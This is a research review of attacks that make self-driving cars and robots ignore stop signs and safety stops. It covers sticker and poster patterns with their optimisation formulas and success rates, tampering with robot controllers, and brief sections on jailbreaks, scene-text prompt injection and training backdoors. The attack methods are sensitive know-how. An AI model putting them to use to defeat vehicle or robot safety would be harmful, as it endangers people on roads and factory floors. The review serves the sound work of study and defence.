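# Attacks that make self-driving vehicles and robots ignore stop signs and safety stops

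## How a vehicle or robot decides to stop, and where that decision can be attacked

An attacker can make a self-driving vehicle drive through a stop sign, or a robot move past a safety limit, by changing the machine's surroundings, instructions, training or software. These attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical way trained models work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases in its taxonomy of the field. Researchers first caused this misreading with stickers in 2017. They have since studied attacks on industrial arms, robots that take orders in ordinary language, and driving models that turn camera images straight into a path.

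A typical self-driving car can misread an image and still stop, because several stages of software lie between the camera and the brakes. Each stage can compensate for a mistake or pass it on.

### From camera to brake

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) follows a stop sign through the detection, tracking, planning and control stages.

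Detection runs anew on every camera frame. An object detector, a model that locates and labels objects in a whole image, draws a box around the sign. In many systems, a classifier, which labels one cropped image, then identifies the sign's type. A widely used German training set has 43 types, and a worldwide one has 313. Detection and classification together are called traffic-sign recognition. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that this task relies on the camera alone, so LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot correct the camera's errors. However, a vehicle that carries a detailed map of its junctions can check the camera's result against the map.

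The tracker links detections across frames. It creates a track for an object only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames, and it keeps the track for a while after the detector loses the object. According to Wang and colleagues, the open driving platform Baidu Apollo needs four consecutive detections to create a track and six consecutive misses to delete it, while Autoware.AI, also an open platform, needs three and five. One research tracker deletes a track only after 40 misses.

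The planner works from the tracker's list. If the list includes a stop sign, the planner computes a speed that falls to zero at the stop line, and the controller turns that plan into brake and steering commands. Braking changes what the camera sees next, so the chain is a closed loop.

How early the sign must reach the list depends on the braking distance, which for a car at speed $v$ slowing at a constant rate $a$ is

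$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at around 15 m for a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), which implies hard braking at about 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², the gentler of the two rates in their tests, the car needs about 26 m. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 35 mph hard braking takes about 20 m.

A car at 30 mph must register the stop sign before it comes within 15 m of the line. Wang and colleagues filmed an unaltered sign on a real road and ran the video through several detectors. YOLOv3, a common fast detector, found the sign in every frame between 15 and 20 m and in 80.1% of frames between 20 and 25 m. Its predecessor, YOLOv2, found it in 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 m and in none beyond 20 m. With YOLOv3, dependable detection begins about 10 m before the 15 m point. The car covers that distance in three quarters of a second, or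 15 frames for a camera taking 20 a second.

An attacker who wants the car to run the sign has to succeed within that stretch. Once a track exists, hiding the sign in only some frames is rarely enough. If an attack makes the detector miss the sign in half of all frames, at random, any given run of six frames will be all misses about 1.6% of the time. If the attack succeeds in 90% of frames, the figure rises to 53%. With the 40-miss tracker, a sign properly tracked at 25 m would still be on the list at 15 m even if the detector never found it again.

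Errors within 15 m of the sign matter much less, and Wang and colleagues treat their effect as negligible because a car that first detects the sign there cannot stop in time anyway. For a car that is already braking, the effect is negligible only if the planner continues the stop after the sign is no longer detected. Otherwise, the car could release its brakes.

Researchers therefore distinguish two measures. The model-level success rate is the share of images or frames in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wants. The system-level success rate is the share of runs in which the whole machine misbehaves, for example by crossing the stop line.

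### When one model does more of the work

Some newer vehicles don't have these separate stages. *AD$^2$* (2026) examines end-to-end systems, in which developers train perception and planning together. These systems turn camera images into a motion plan, which a conventional controller then follows. Braking distance is unchanged, but there is no explicit list of objects with a fixed count of frames for adding or dropping a sign. An attacker can succeed by keeping the planned speed up or bending the planned path, without removing the sign from such a list. Defenders also lose a convenient check, because the output need not show whether the model registered the sign.

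Errors can also build up over time. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which another vehicle, while driving realistically, gradually diverts a camera-guided car from its route by influencing it over many cycles of perception, planning and control. Testing single frames would not reveal this effect.

Directing a robot with a language model adds a stage at the top. The model receives a person's order in ordinary words, a description or picture of the scene, and a list of actions the robot can perform. It then writes a sequence of those actions, which conventional software carries out. A model that takes images and text and answers in text is called a vision-language model. A vision-language-action model outputs robot motions or a driving path directly.

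In such a robot, the rule "stop if a person comes near" may be only a sentence in the model's instructions, in which case it works only as far as the model follows it. The rule may instead be a separate function below the model that stops the robot regardless of the model's plan. Industrial robotics has long required this second arrangement.

### How an industrial or mobile robot stops

The current safety standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), distinguishes an emergency stop, a protective stop and a normal stop. A person triggers the emergency stop, usually with a red button, when something has gone wrong. A safeguard such as a light curtain, gate switch or laser scanner triggers the protective stop automatically when somebody enters the danger area. The normal stop is the ordinary end of a task.

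OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes a monitored stop in which the robot's motors keep their power and the safety system checks that the robot stays still. Any movement triggers an immediate stop, and the robot may resume without anyone pressing a button once the area is clear. Robots that share space with people may also limit their power and force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. A robot is limited to 250 mm per second while a worker programs it from within its reach.

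Speed and separation monitoring comes closest to the car's problem. Here the robot must keep far enough from a person to be able to halt before they touch. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, built a prototype around an equation then under discussion for the international specification:

$$S = K_H(T_R + T_B) + K_R T_R + \frac{K_R^2}{2A} + C$$

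$S$ is the minimum distance. $K_H$ and $K_R$ are the speeds of the human and the robot, $T_R$ is the time the system takes to detect the person and trigger a stop, and $T_B = K_R/A$ is the time the robot takes to brake at deceleration $A$. The first term is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes, and the second is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake. The third is the robot's braking distance, which has the same form as the car's. $C$ is a margin for the size of both bodies and for errors in measuring their positions. According to *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, the published specification has separate terms for position errors.

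If a person walks at 2 m/s, the prototype's default, and a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s², the distance is 1.85 m plus the margin. If the robot moves at 2 m/s instead, the distance is 3.8 m plus the margin.

The prototype detected people with two laser scanners mounted about 0.4 m above the floor. It treated anything that moved in the scanners' plane as an object to avoid and didn't need to recognize it as a person, so a printed shirt pattern of the kind that can fool a camera model would have no effect. But one person could block the scanners' view of another. The system also ignored places where fixed objects had stood when an operator recorded the background, so after someone moved such an object, a person could enter unseen through the gap.

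Mobile robots apply the same idea while driving. OSHA describes them as navigating on their own, with sensors that detect obstacles and software that steers around them or avoids a collision. To stop in time, they must watch an area that moves with them and grows with their speed.

These functions run on separate hardware because a safety function has to meet a rated reliability, which is far easier to show for a small dedicated circuit or safety processor, with its own wiring to the motors' power, than for everything else the robot runs. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the automation equipment maker KEBA, reports that the minimum used to be "Performance Level d, Category 3", which in practice means that no single fault may disable the function. The 2025 edition of the standard accepts alternatives, including a chance of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one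 failure in 2.3 million hours. A robot's main controller runs long programs that its users keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways such a program may fail. Hence Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a company safety rule, requires a protective stop and an independent emergency stop on every robot system, and OSHA defines a limiting device as one that halts the robot independently of its control program.

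These ratings cover accidental faults and don't account for deliberate changes to settings, which now include many safety limits. OSHA notes that some built-in safety functions are software not visible from outside the robot. It suggests comparing checksums (short codes computed from stored data) to check whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection. In 2017 researchers showed that an attacker could change such settings on industrial robots. ISO's 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements.

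The old separation between safety functions and trained models is also becoming less clean. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people in a shared workspace and sets the robot's speed based on where they are. The robot therefore doesn't have to crawl whenever someone is in the room, but a trained model that can make errors now helps decide how fast it may go.

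### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the basic form the attacker looks for the small change that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is the correct answer and $f$ is the model. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker chooses the change $\delta$ but must keep its size within $\varepsilon$, so that a person would hardly notice it.

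Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to make the loss small. The attack leaves those numbers alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. The simplest method, which Pavlitska and colleagues describe, is the fast gradient sign method. It computes, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

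$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Each pixel's shift has little effect alone, but an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels or more, and the effects add up because they all work in the same direction. Later methods repeat the step many times with smaller shifts.

Attackers can't adjust every pixel that a passing car's camera records, so physical attacks limit where the change appears instead of how strong it is. The change can be plainly visible, but it must fit on a sticker or a sign and work across different distances, angles and weather. To make it work across these conditions, attackers maximize the average loss over many simulated views instead of the loss on one image, an approach called expectation over transformation. Simulated views can differ from real ones, which is one reason a pattern that works on a screen may fail on a road.

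Computing the gradient requires access to the model. An attack built with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. People outside the company that makes the car rarely have that knowledge, and Wang and colleagues say that assuming it limits how practical their own attack is. A transfer attack avoids the problem by building the altered input on a substitute model and trying it on a target whose inner workings are unknown. This can work because models trained on similar data often share errors. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an early demonstration on traffic signs in which the attackers could see only the label the target gave each input. They trained a substitute on those labels, attacked the substitute, and found that the altered signs fooled the target as well. Other attackers skip the substitute and search by trial and error, which requires sending the target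 many queries and is therefore feasible in a laboratory but not beside a road.

Attacks also differ in the mistake they aim to cause. A hiding attack makes a real sign or object go undetected, so the car drives on. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign or object that is not there, which is likely to cause sudden braking with traffic behind. With Apollo's settings, a false sign has to last only four frames before the tracker adds it to its list of objects, while a real sign already on the list has to vanish for six before the tracker removes it. A third kind of attack makes the detector find the stop sign but label it as something else, which has the same effect as hiding it if the planner looks only for stop signs.

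### Four points of attack

An attacker can interfere with the stopping decision at four points: what the sensor detects, what the model is told, what the model has learned, and the controller's own software and settings.

To change what a sensor detects, an attacker needs access to the road or room in front of the machine, but not to the machine itself. These attacks include stickers, posters, projected light and interference with sensors other than cameras. But the attacker can't control the vehicle's speed, its angle of approach or the weather.

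Machines that take instructions in language can be attacked through what their model is told. A jailbreak is an instruction crafted to make a language model do what it was trained to refuse. The attacker need not be the person giving the orders. NIST lists indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction reaches the model inside other material that it processes. For a robot with a camera, that material can be a written notice. A scene-text attack places readable text in a machine's surroundings so that its model obeys it. The text enters through the camera, as a sticker does, but the attack works because the model reads the text correctly, so improving the model's vision would not stop it.

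An attacker can also act long before the machine is on the road. A backdoor is hidden behavior trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so a car could pass every ordinary test and still fail at a sign with a particular mark. NIST describes attackers who control part of the training data and suppliers who add malicious code to a model. It also notes that exposure grows as organizations build on models that others have trained.

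NIST leaves the controller's software and settings to conventional computer security. A study of attacks on a machine has to include them, because tampering with them may have the same result on the road or factory floor. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tests altered camera images, hijacked control signals and disrupted timing on real vehicle hardware, and compares how far each makes the controls deviate. An attack on the controller can work without any model making a mistake. Suppose the robot in the example above is moving at 2 m/s, and its settings say it can brake at 4 m/s² when it can only brake at 2 m/s². It would measure the person's position perfectly and still let them come as close as 2.3 m, when it needs 3.8 m to stop.

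## 2017 to 2018: stickers on stop signs and the first dispute over the danger

At the start of 2017, researchers knew that small changes to a digital image could make a model mislabel it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had also printed altered images, photographed them with a phone from close by and nearly head-on, and found that a classifier still got many of them wrong. But a camera in a moving car sees a sign from changing distances and angles, and nobody had shown that an altered sign could keep fooling a model throughout the approach.

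*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) tested whether the existing attacks would work under those conditions. The researchers altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, allowing larger changes than usual, and printed the results on A4 paper. From 0.5 m away, the detector YOLO found the sign in 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by one of the stronger methods. From 1.5 m, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference.

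They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times with a camera on the windshield. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over its recent frames, so a few bad frames would do no harm. Their conclusion was more cautious than the title: "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

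The experiment had weaknesses. At 1.5 m, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints, which left little room for an attack to show any effect. Greater distance also didn't always weaken an attack. With one pattern designed to fool a classifier, YOLO's detection rate relative to unaltered prints fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m. The attack designed for YOLO was crude. It pushed every number in the detector's output toward zero, including the box coordinates, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this made the attack much less efficient. Most importantly, they had computed each pattern for a single fixed image, so nothing in the method favored patterns that would also work from other viewpoints. They ended by asking whether anyone could construct an example that worked under most viewing conditions.

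### One pattern for many views

Two groups posted answers that same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, the method of averaging over many simulated views. It solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. $T$ is a range of possible views, and $t$ is one view drawn from it at random, for example rotated by ten degrees, slightly darker and half as large. $P(y^*\mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong label $y^*$ for that view, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the views. The second term subtracts a penalty for visible change, where $d$ measures the difference in color roughly as a human eye would perceive it and $\lambda$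 sets how much that difference counts.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the program picks a batch of random views, calculates how the image should change for each one, and applies the average of those changes. A change that helps in one view but hurts in the others largely cancels out.

Athalye and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 images and tested each one under 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of the views. In October they extended the method to solid objects by treating the rendering of a three-dimensional model as one more transformation. They printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, something else wrong 16 times and a turtle twice. They also printed a baseball meant to be labeled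 an espresso, and the classifier gave it that label in 59 photographs.

This settled the general question that Lu and colleagues had raised, at least for classifiers. But the wider the range of views a pattern must cover, the larger the change it needs. In early demonstrations at OpenAI, a picture of a cat that fooled a classifier at many sizes had only slightly blurred fur, while one that worked at many sizes and orientations had obvious marks of tampering.

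### The RP2 stickers

The other answer dealt with real road signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

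The first term keeps the change small. $M_x$ is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that limits changes to chosen parts of the sign and excludes the background, which an attacker can't control. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the size of the masked change, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that size. Eykholt and colleagues chose the mask in two passes. They first let the pattern spread over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in the few areas where it had the most effect. They then confined it to those areas, in shapes that resembled graffiti.

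The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far the pattern's colors are from those a printer can produce. For each color in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the printable colors. The product is zero if the color matches a printable one and grows as the color moves away from all of them.

The last term pushes the classifier toward the label the attacker wants. $X^V$ is a collection of pictures of the sign, and $x_i$ is one of them. $T_i$ rotates and scales the pattern to fit the sign in that picture. $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $J$ is the loss, measured here against the attacker's label, so the attacker minimizes it instead of maximizing it. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views, but $X^V$ also contained real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light.

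Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of both. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 types of American sign, classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German sign collection with American stop signs swapped in, classified 95.7% correctly. The laboratory test used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, the researchers used a phone in a car to record the approach, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

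Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier LISA-CNN label it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 laboratory positions and in 84.8% of the drive-by frames. With similar stickers, GTSRB-CNN classified a stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the positions and 87.5% of the frames. A full-size poster of a subtly altered stop sign fooled LISA-CNN every time in both tests, while stickers shaped like graffiti lettering fooled it only 67% of the time in the laboratory. LISA-CNN classified the unaltered stop sign correctly every time.

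A majority vote across frames would have failed against these stickers, because the classifier made the same mistake in most of them. In some frames, though, the wrong label led by only a small margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit sign a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. Other researchers later retested RP2 in a full driving system and on production cars.

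### Cropped signs and whole scenes

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a person had cropped the sign from each image by hand before it reached the RP2 classifier. A car has to find the sign in a whole street scene, so a classifier of cropped signs is useful only as part of a detector. They ran the RP2 team's pictures and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered stop signs in all the pictures, and in the videos they detected them about as well as real ones. The difference from the RP2 results was so large that Lu and colleagues saw no point in a significance test.

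They gave several reasons why a detector might be harder to fool than a classifier. The RP2 classifiers were given signs that had been cropped along their edges and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle that an attack on a car would have to survive. A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern lands in a different place within the box each time. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which the crop removes. Finally, the classifiers worked on 32 by 32 pixel images, while each prediction in YOLO drew on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many, so an attacker would probably have to change more pixels.

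Eykholt and colleagues later tested the cropping argument on their own classifiers by cropping the signs less carefully, leaving most of each sign in the picture. The share of images given the intended wrong label fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, but the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively. Neat crops had therefore helped the attacker choose the wrong label but were not needed to cause an error, and almost any wrong label for a stop sign is dangerous for a car.

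The RP2 team had built its stickers to fool LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so running them through YOLO tested whether the attack would transfer to a detector, a very different kind of model. Its failure left open whether a pattern designed for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that detectors might not be immune and claimed only that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object.

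### Attacks built for detectors

Two months later, three of the same researchers did so themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed real stop signs from an approaching camera and looked for one pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across many frames. When they inserted the patterns digitally into the videos, the detector almost never detected the sign, and with one pattern it did so in only 1 of 110 frames.

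Printed versions were much less effective. Faster R-CNN found the sign carrying that same pattern in 121 of 185 frames (65%) and an ordinary, smaller stop sign nearby in 58%. Only the most extreme of three patterns had a clear effect. Faster R-CNN found that sign in 37% of frames and the ordinary one in 74%, though the dark trees behind the patterned sign may have helped to hide it. Patterns that covered only a small part of the sign mostly failed. Lu and colleagues concluded that a detector's search for boxes acts as a kind of natural defense, because every pattern that worked had to be large and obvious.

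The RP2 team posted its own reply that month. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, reported that YOLO detected a real stop sign with stickers on it only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The note gave few results, and the team withheld the algorithm until a fuller paper the following year.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) got much stronger results on the road. Its target, Faster R-CNN, first proposes many overlapping regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. The detector can find the sign from a single correctly classified region, so the attack has to change the classification of all of them together. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over all the regions and, using expectation over transformation, over many simulated backgrounds, sizes and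 angles. The step that discards redundant regions has no usable gradient, so they ran it first and treated the remaining regions as fixed while they adjusted the pattern. They left the white lettering unchanged so that people could still read the sign.

They designed one pattern to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball and one as anything other than a stop sign. In indoor photographs from 15 camera positions, Faster R-CNN labeled the sign with the person pattern a person in 87% and failed to detect a stop sign in 93%. It labeled the sign with the sports-ball pattern a sports ball in only 40%, but again failed to detect a stop sign in 93%. Fainter versions of the patterns were far less effective, with the person label falling to 13%.

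For the road test, they placed each altered sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove toward the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. The detector found the real sign in every frame, but it recognized an altered sign as a stop sign in only one of the 1,217 frames across the three videos. In most frames, it detected nothing where the altered sign stood. A tracker that needs several consecutive detections would never have registered an altered sign.

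The attack succeeded against one detector, whose workings the attackers knew completely. When Chen and colleagues ran other detectors on the 15 indoor photographs of the third pattern, six of those detectors found a stop sign in every photograph. Results for the person pattern varied, with one other detector finding the stop sign in 1 photograph and another finding it in all 15. Chen and colleagues also doubted that a real car would use a detector like the one they attacked, since a safety system has little need to detect sports balls.

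The RP2 team's fuller paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, set out what they called a disappearance attack, a hiding attack on YOLOv2. That detector divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 chances to find the sign. The attack minimizes the best of those chances,

$$J_d=\max_{s,\,b}\ P(s,b,\text{stop sign})$$

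where $P$ is the probability of a stop sign in box $b$ of cell $s$. Once the highest value drops below the detection threshold, so have all the others. Early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers placed and rotated it at random during the optimization. They also replaced RP2's size penalty with one that favors smooth patterns, because fine detail disappears with distance.

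They tested two attacks, a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of stickers, and filmed each indoors and outdoors. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the attacks. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
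| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The attack was less effective outdoors, and even less effective on a detector it wasn't built for. Its weakest result came from stickers tested outdoors against Faster R-CNN, which still found the sign in four out of five frames. The study gives no detection rate for an unaltered sign filmed the same way, so some of the misses may have happened even without the stickers.

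Each recording began 30 feet, or about 9 m, from the sign. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so every frame in the table came too late for it to stop at the sign. A car braking hard could stop within 9 m only if it was going slower than about 23 mph. Eykholt and colleagues didn't film from a moving vehicle, and they left open whether their attack would defeat a complete control system.

They also tried an appearing attack, in which stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLOv2 detect stop signs that weren't there. It worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, and they described it as preliminary.

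### Why not just remove the sign?

By mid-2018 researchers had shown that a physical pattern could fool a detector, and the dispute was now over whether any attacker would bother to use one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that the stop-sign scenario was a poor guide to real threats. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method. The paper mainly criticized the large literature on defenses, which measured security by a model's resistance to tiny changes in an image.

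They pointed out that someone who wants driverless cars to crash at a junction has no reason to keep the change to the sign tiny. The attacker can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work against every model, in any light and from any angle. An adversarial pattern takes skill to make and may not transfer to the car's actual model, and the weak transfer results of 2018 support that doubt.

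Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that, whether or not anyone attacks it, a self-driving car has to deal safely with signs blown over by the wind, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and people wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A defense that made a model more resistant to tiny changes but worse at reading ordinary signs could therefore leave the car less safe.

The best reply is that a sign lying on the ground is missing for human drivers too, so someone will probably report it. An altered sign that people still read correctly doesn't affect human traffic, so the hazard can stay in place longer and looks less like sabotage. Gilmer and colleagues conceded in general terms that a less noticeable change may give an attacker better deniability and more time before discovery. The RP2 team had designed its attack to go unnoticed, reasoning that drivers expect graffiti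 and ignore it. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) likewise notes that stickers on road signs are common and that nobody rushes to remove them.

Other researchers are less sure that such changes would escape attention. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that road signs have plain, uniform designs on which any addition stands out, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) says it is a significant challenge to keep a patch in place for long without detection. The attack by Chen and colleagues had the best results on the road but was one of the hardest to pass off as ordinary graffiti. They described their patterns as overt, expected people to notice them, and thought a trained person might even guess their purpose.

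Neither side had much evidence about how people react to altered signs. A user study in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a hint, although it concerned images meant to make a model detect a sign that isn't there. Of the participants who saw one type of artificial image containing the word "STOP", 68% took it for a stop sign and 63% thought it might appear in daily life. If lettering matters that much to people, a sign with its lettering intact could probably be altered a good deal and still stop human drivers. The study didn't examine whether they would also report it.

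The reply that attacks can be selective is weaker for the stickers of this period, which couldn't target a particular car. They could fool machines but not people and, because they transferred poorly, one model but not another. As *SLAP* (2020) points out, a fixed patch affects every vehicle that passes, and passengers whose cars keep running the same stop sign will become suspicious. Later designs try to solve this. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a patch that has no effect until a trigger appears, such as a nearby traffic cone or colored light on the patch.

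The objection of Gilmer and colleagues therefore holds for an attacker who simply wants an accident at some junction, but it is much weaker for one who wants a lasting hazard that affects only machines. Their engineering advice is useful in both cases, since a car with stop signs marked on its map can stop for a hidden sign just as it would for a fallen one. A misread sign is slightly harder to handle than a missing one, because the camera gives a definite reading, such as the "Speed Limit 45" produced by the RP2 stickers, and the car must choose between that reading and its map.

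### How weak the early targets were

The models that researchers attacked in these years were poor stand-ins for the ones in cars. Pavlitska and colleagues note in their survey that the early detector attacks targeted general-purpose detectors, which could recognize 80 kinds of everyday object but no road sign other than the stop sign. The classifiers were made for road signs, but they were unusually easy to fool.

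Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and a third standard sign classifier with five general-purpose image classifiers of similar or smaller size. They trained all eight on both the American and the German signs. Every model classified more than 99% of unaltered American signs correctly, so this accuracy did not indicate how the models would perform under attack. They then computed two patterns against each model, one resembling dirt or graffiti and one plainly visible.

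The general-purpose models were harder to fool than LISA-CNN, especially with the inconspicuous pattern. When that pattern was on an American stop sign, LISA-CNN classified the sign as the attacker's chosen speed limit with 95% confidence. Three of the general-purpose models also misread the sign, but with only 31% to 47% confidence, and the other two did not. With the visible pattern, two of the general-purpose models misread the sign with about 90% confidence, compared with 99% for LISA-CNN.

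Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner also printed the signs for the three standard classifiers, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera toward them. LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, gave the attacker's label in every frame with either pattern. The same network trained on German signs did so in 1.7% of frames with the inconspicuous pattern and 39% with the visible one. GTSRB-CNN, also trained on German signs, did so in 2.7% and 4.6%. RP2 had achieved 87.5% on its own version of GTSRB-CNN, but with a different attack and different training images. The training data evidently mattered as much as the design of the network. The researchers suspect that training on American signs made LISA-CNN easier to fool because that collection was smaller, with 6,834 images in their version against 51,839 in the German one. They didn't print signs for the general-purpose models, which they tested only on digital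 images.

They recommended testing new attacks on a wider range of models. Two months later, *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) presented stickers that go in the same place on every type of sign, and again used LISA-CNN to test them.

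## From 2015: robot controllers and safety systems whose limits could be altered

Other researchers, mostly from computer security, attacked the software that carries a robot's commands and stores its limits. This work began in 2015, two years before the stop-sign stickers. Unlike printed patterns, which work only against machines that rely on a camera, these attacks didn't target the camera, and the early ones didn't involve a trained model. They matter for AI-driven robots because those robots use the same kind of controller.

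### A surgical robot and its emergency stop

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues attacked the Raven II, a two-armed research robot that a surgeon controls from a distant console. The console sends about a thousand messages a second, each with a small change in the arms' position or grip, and the robot sends back video. The researchers connected their own computer to the same network. Twenty engineering students stood in for surgeons, moving rubber blocks across a pegboard in a simplified version of a standard training task.

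Delaying the messages was enough to disrupt the work. Without delay, three of the students finished in 33 to 65 seconds. When each message arrived between 100 and 250 milliseconds late, one of them took 87 seconds and the other two took about nine minutes. Even when altered commands completely inverted the two arms, the students adjusted within a second and a half, and all five who took this test finished. But random mixtures of changes to the commands made them drop blocks or hit the emergency stop.

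The Raven accepted any correctly formed command from any computer, so the researchers also sent it their own commands and made it ignore the surgeon's console.

The researchers then exploited a safety feature in the Raven's software, which halts the whole robot whenever a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. A single such command from the attacking computer stopped the robot, and repeating it kept the robot from restarting, which made surgery impossible. The stop worked as designed, but anyone on the network could trigger it, and a patient in the middle of an operation can still be in danger after the robot stops moving.

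Bonaci and colleagues found that the main remedy, encrypting the data, added no noticeable processor load and took about 3 megabytes of memory. Encryption and a check on who sent each command would together have blocked many of the attacks. But encrypting all the video might slow the system too much, and neither measure helps if an attacker floods or jams the link.

### A factory robot with a false display

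Two years later, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, examined a six-axis arm from ABB, one of the largest robot makers. They judged attacks by three requirements. Accuracy means that the robot reads its sensors correctly and moves within an acceptable error. Safety means that operators get correct information and can trigger emergency procedures that work quickly. Integrity means that the robot doesn't damage itself. They described five classes of attack:

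| Attack | What the attacker changes | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Motor tuning, speed limits, or data on the arm, load or brakes | Safety, integrity, accuracy |
| Alteration of the state the user sees | The display on the operator's handheld unit | Safety |
| Alteration of the robot's real state | The operating mode, or a stop function built in software | Safety, integrity, accuracy |
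| Production logic tampering | The program for the robot's task | Safety, integrity, accuracy |
| Calibration tampering | The corrections applied to joint sensors | Safety, integrity, accuracy |

They found flaws that gave a remote attacker complete control of the robot's main computer, and tried three of the attacks. In the first, they changed one tuning value for one joint and programmed the arm to move in a straight line. The arm strayed from the line by less than 2 mm, which is enough to ruin some workpieces and could weaken a weld without anyone noticing.

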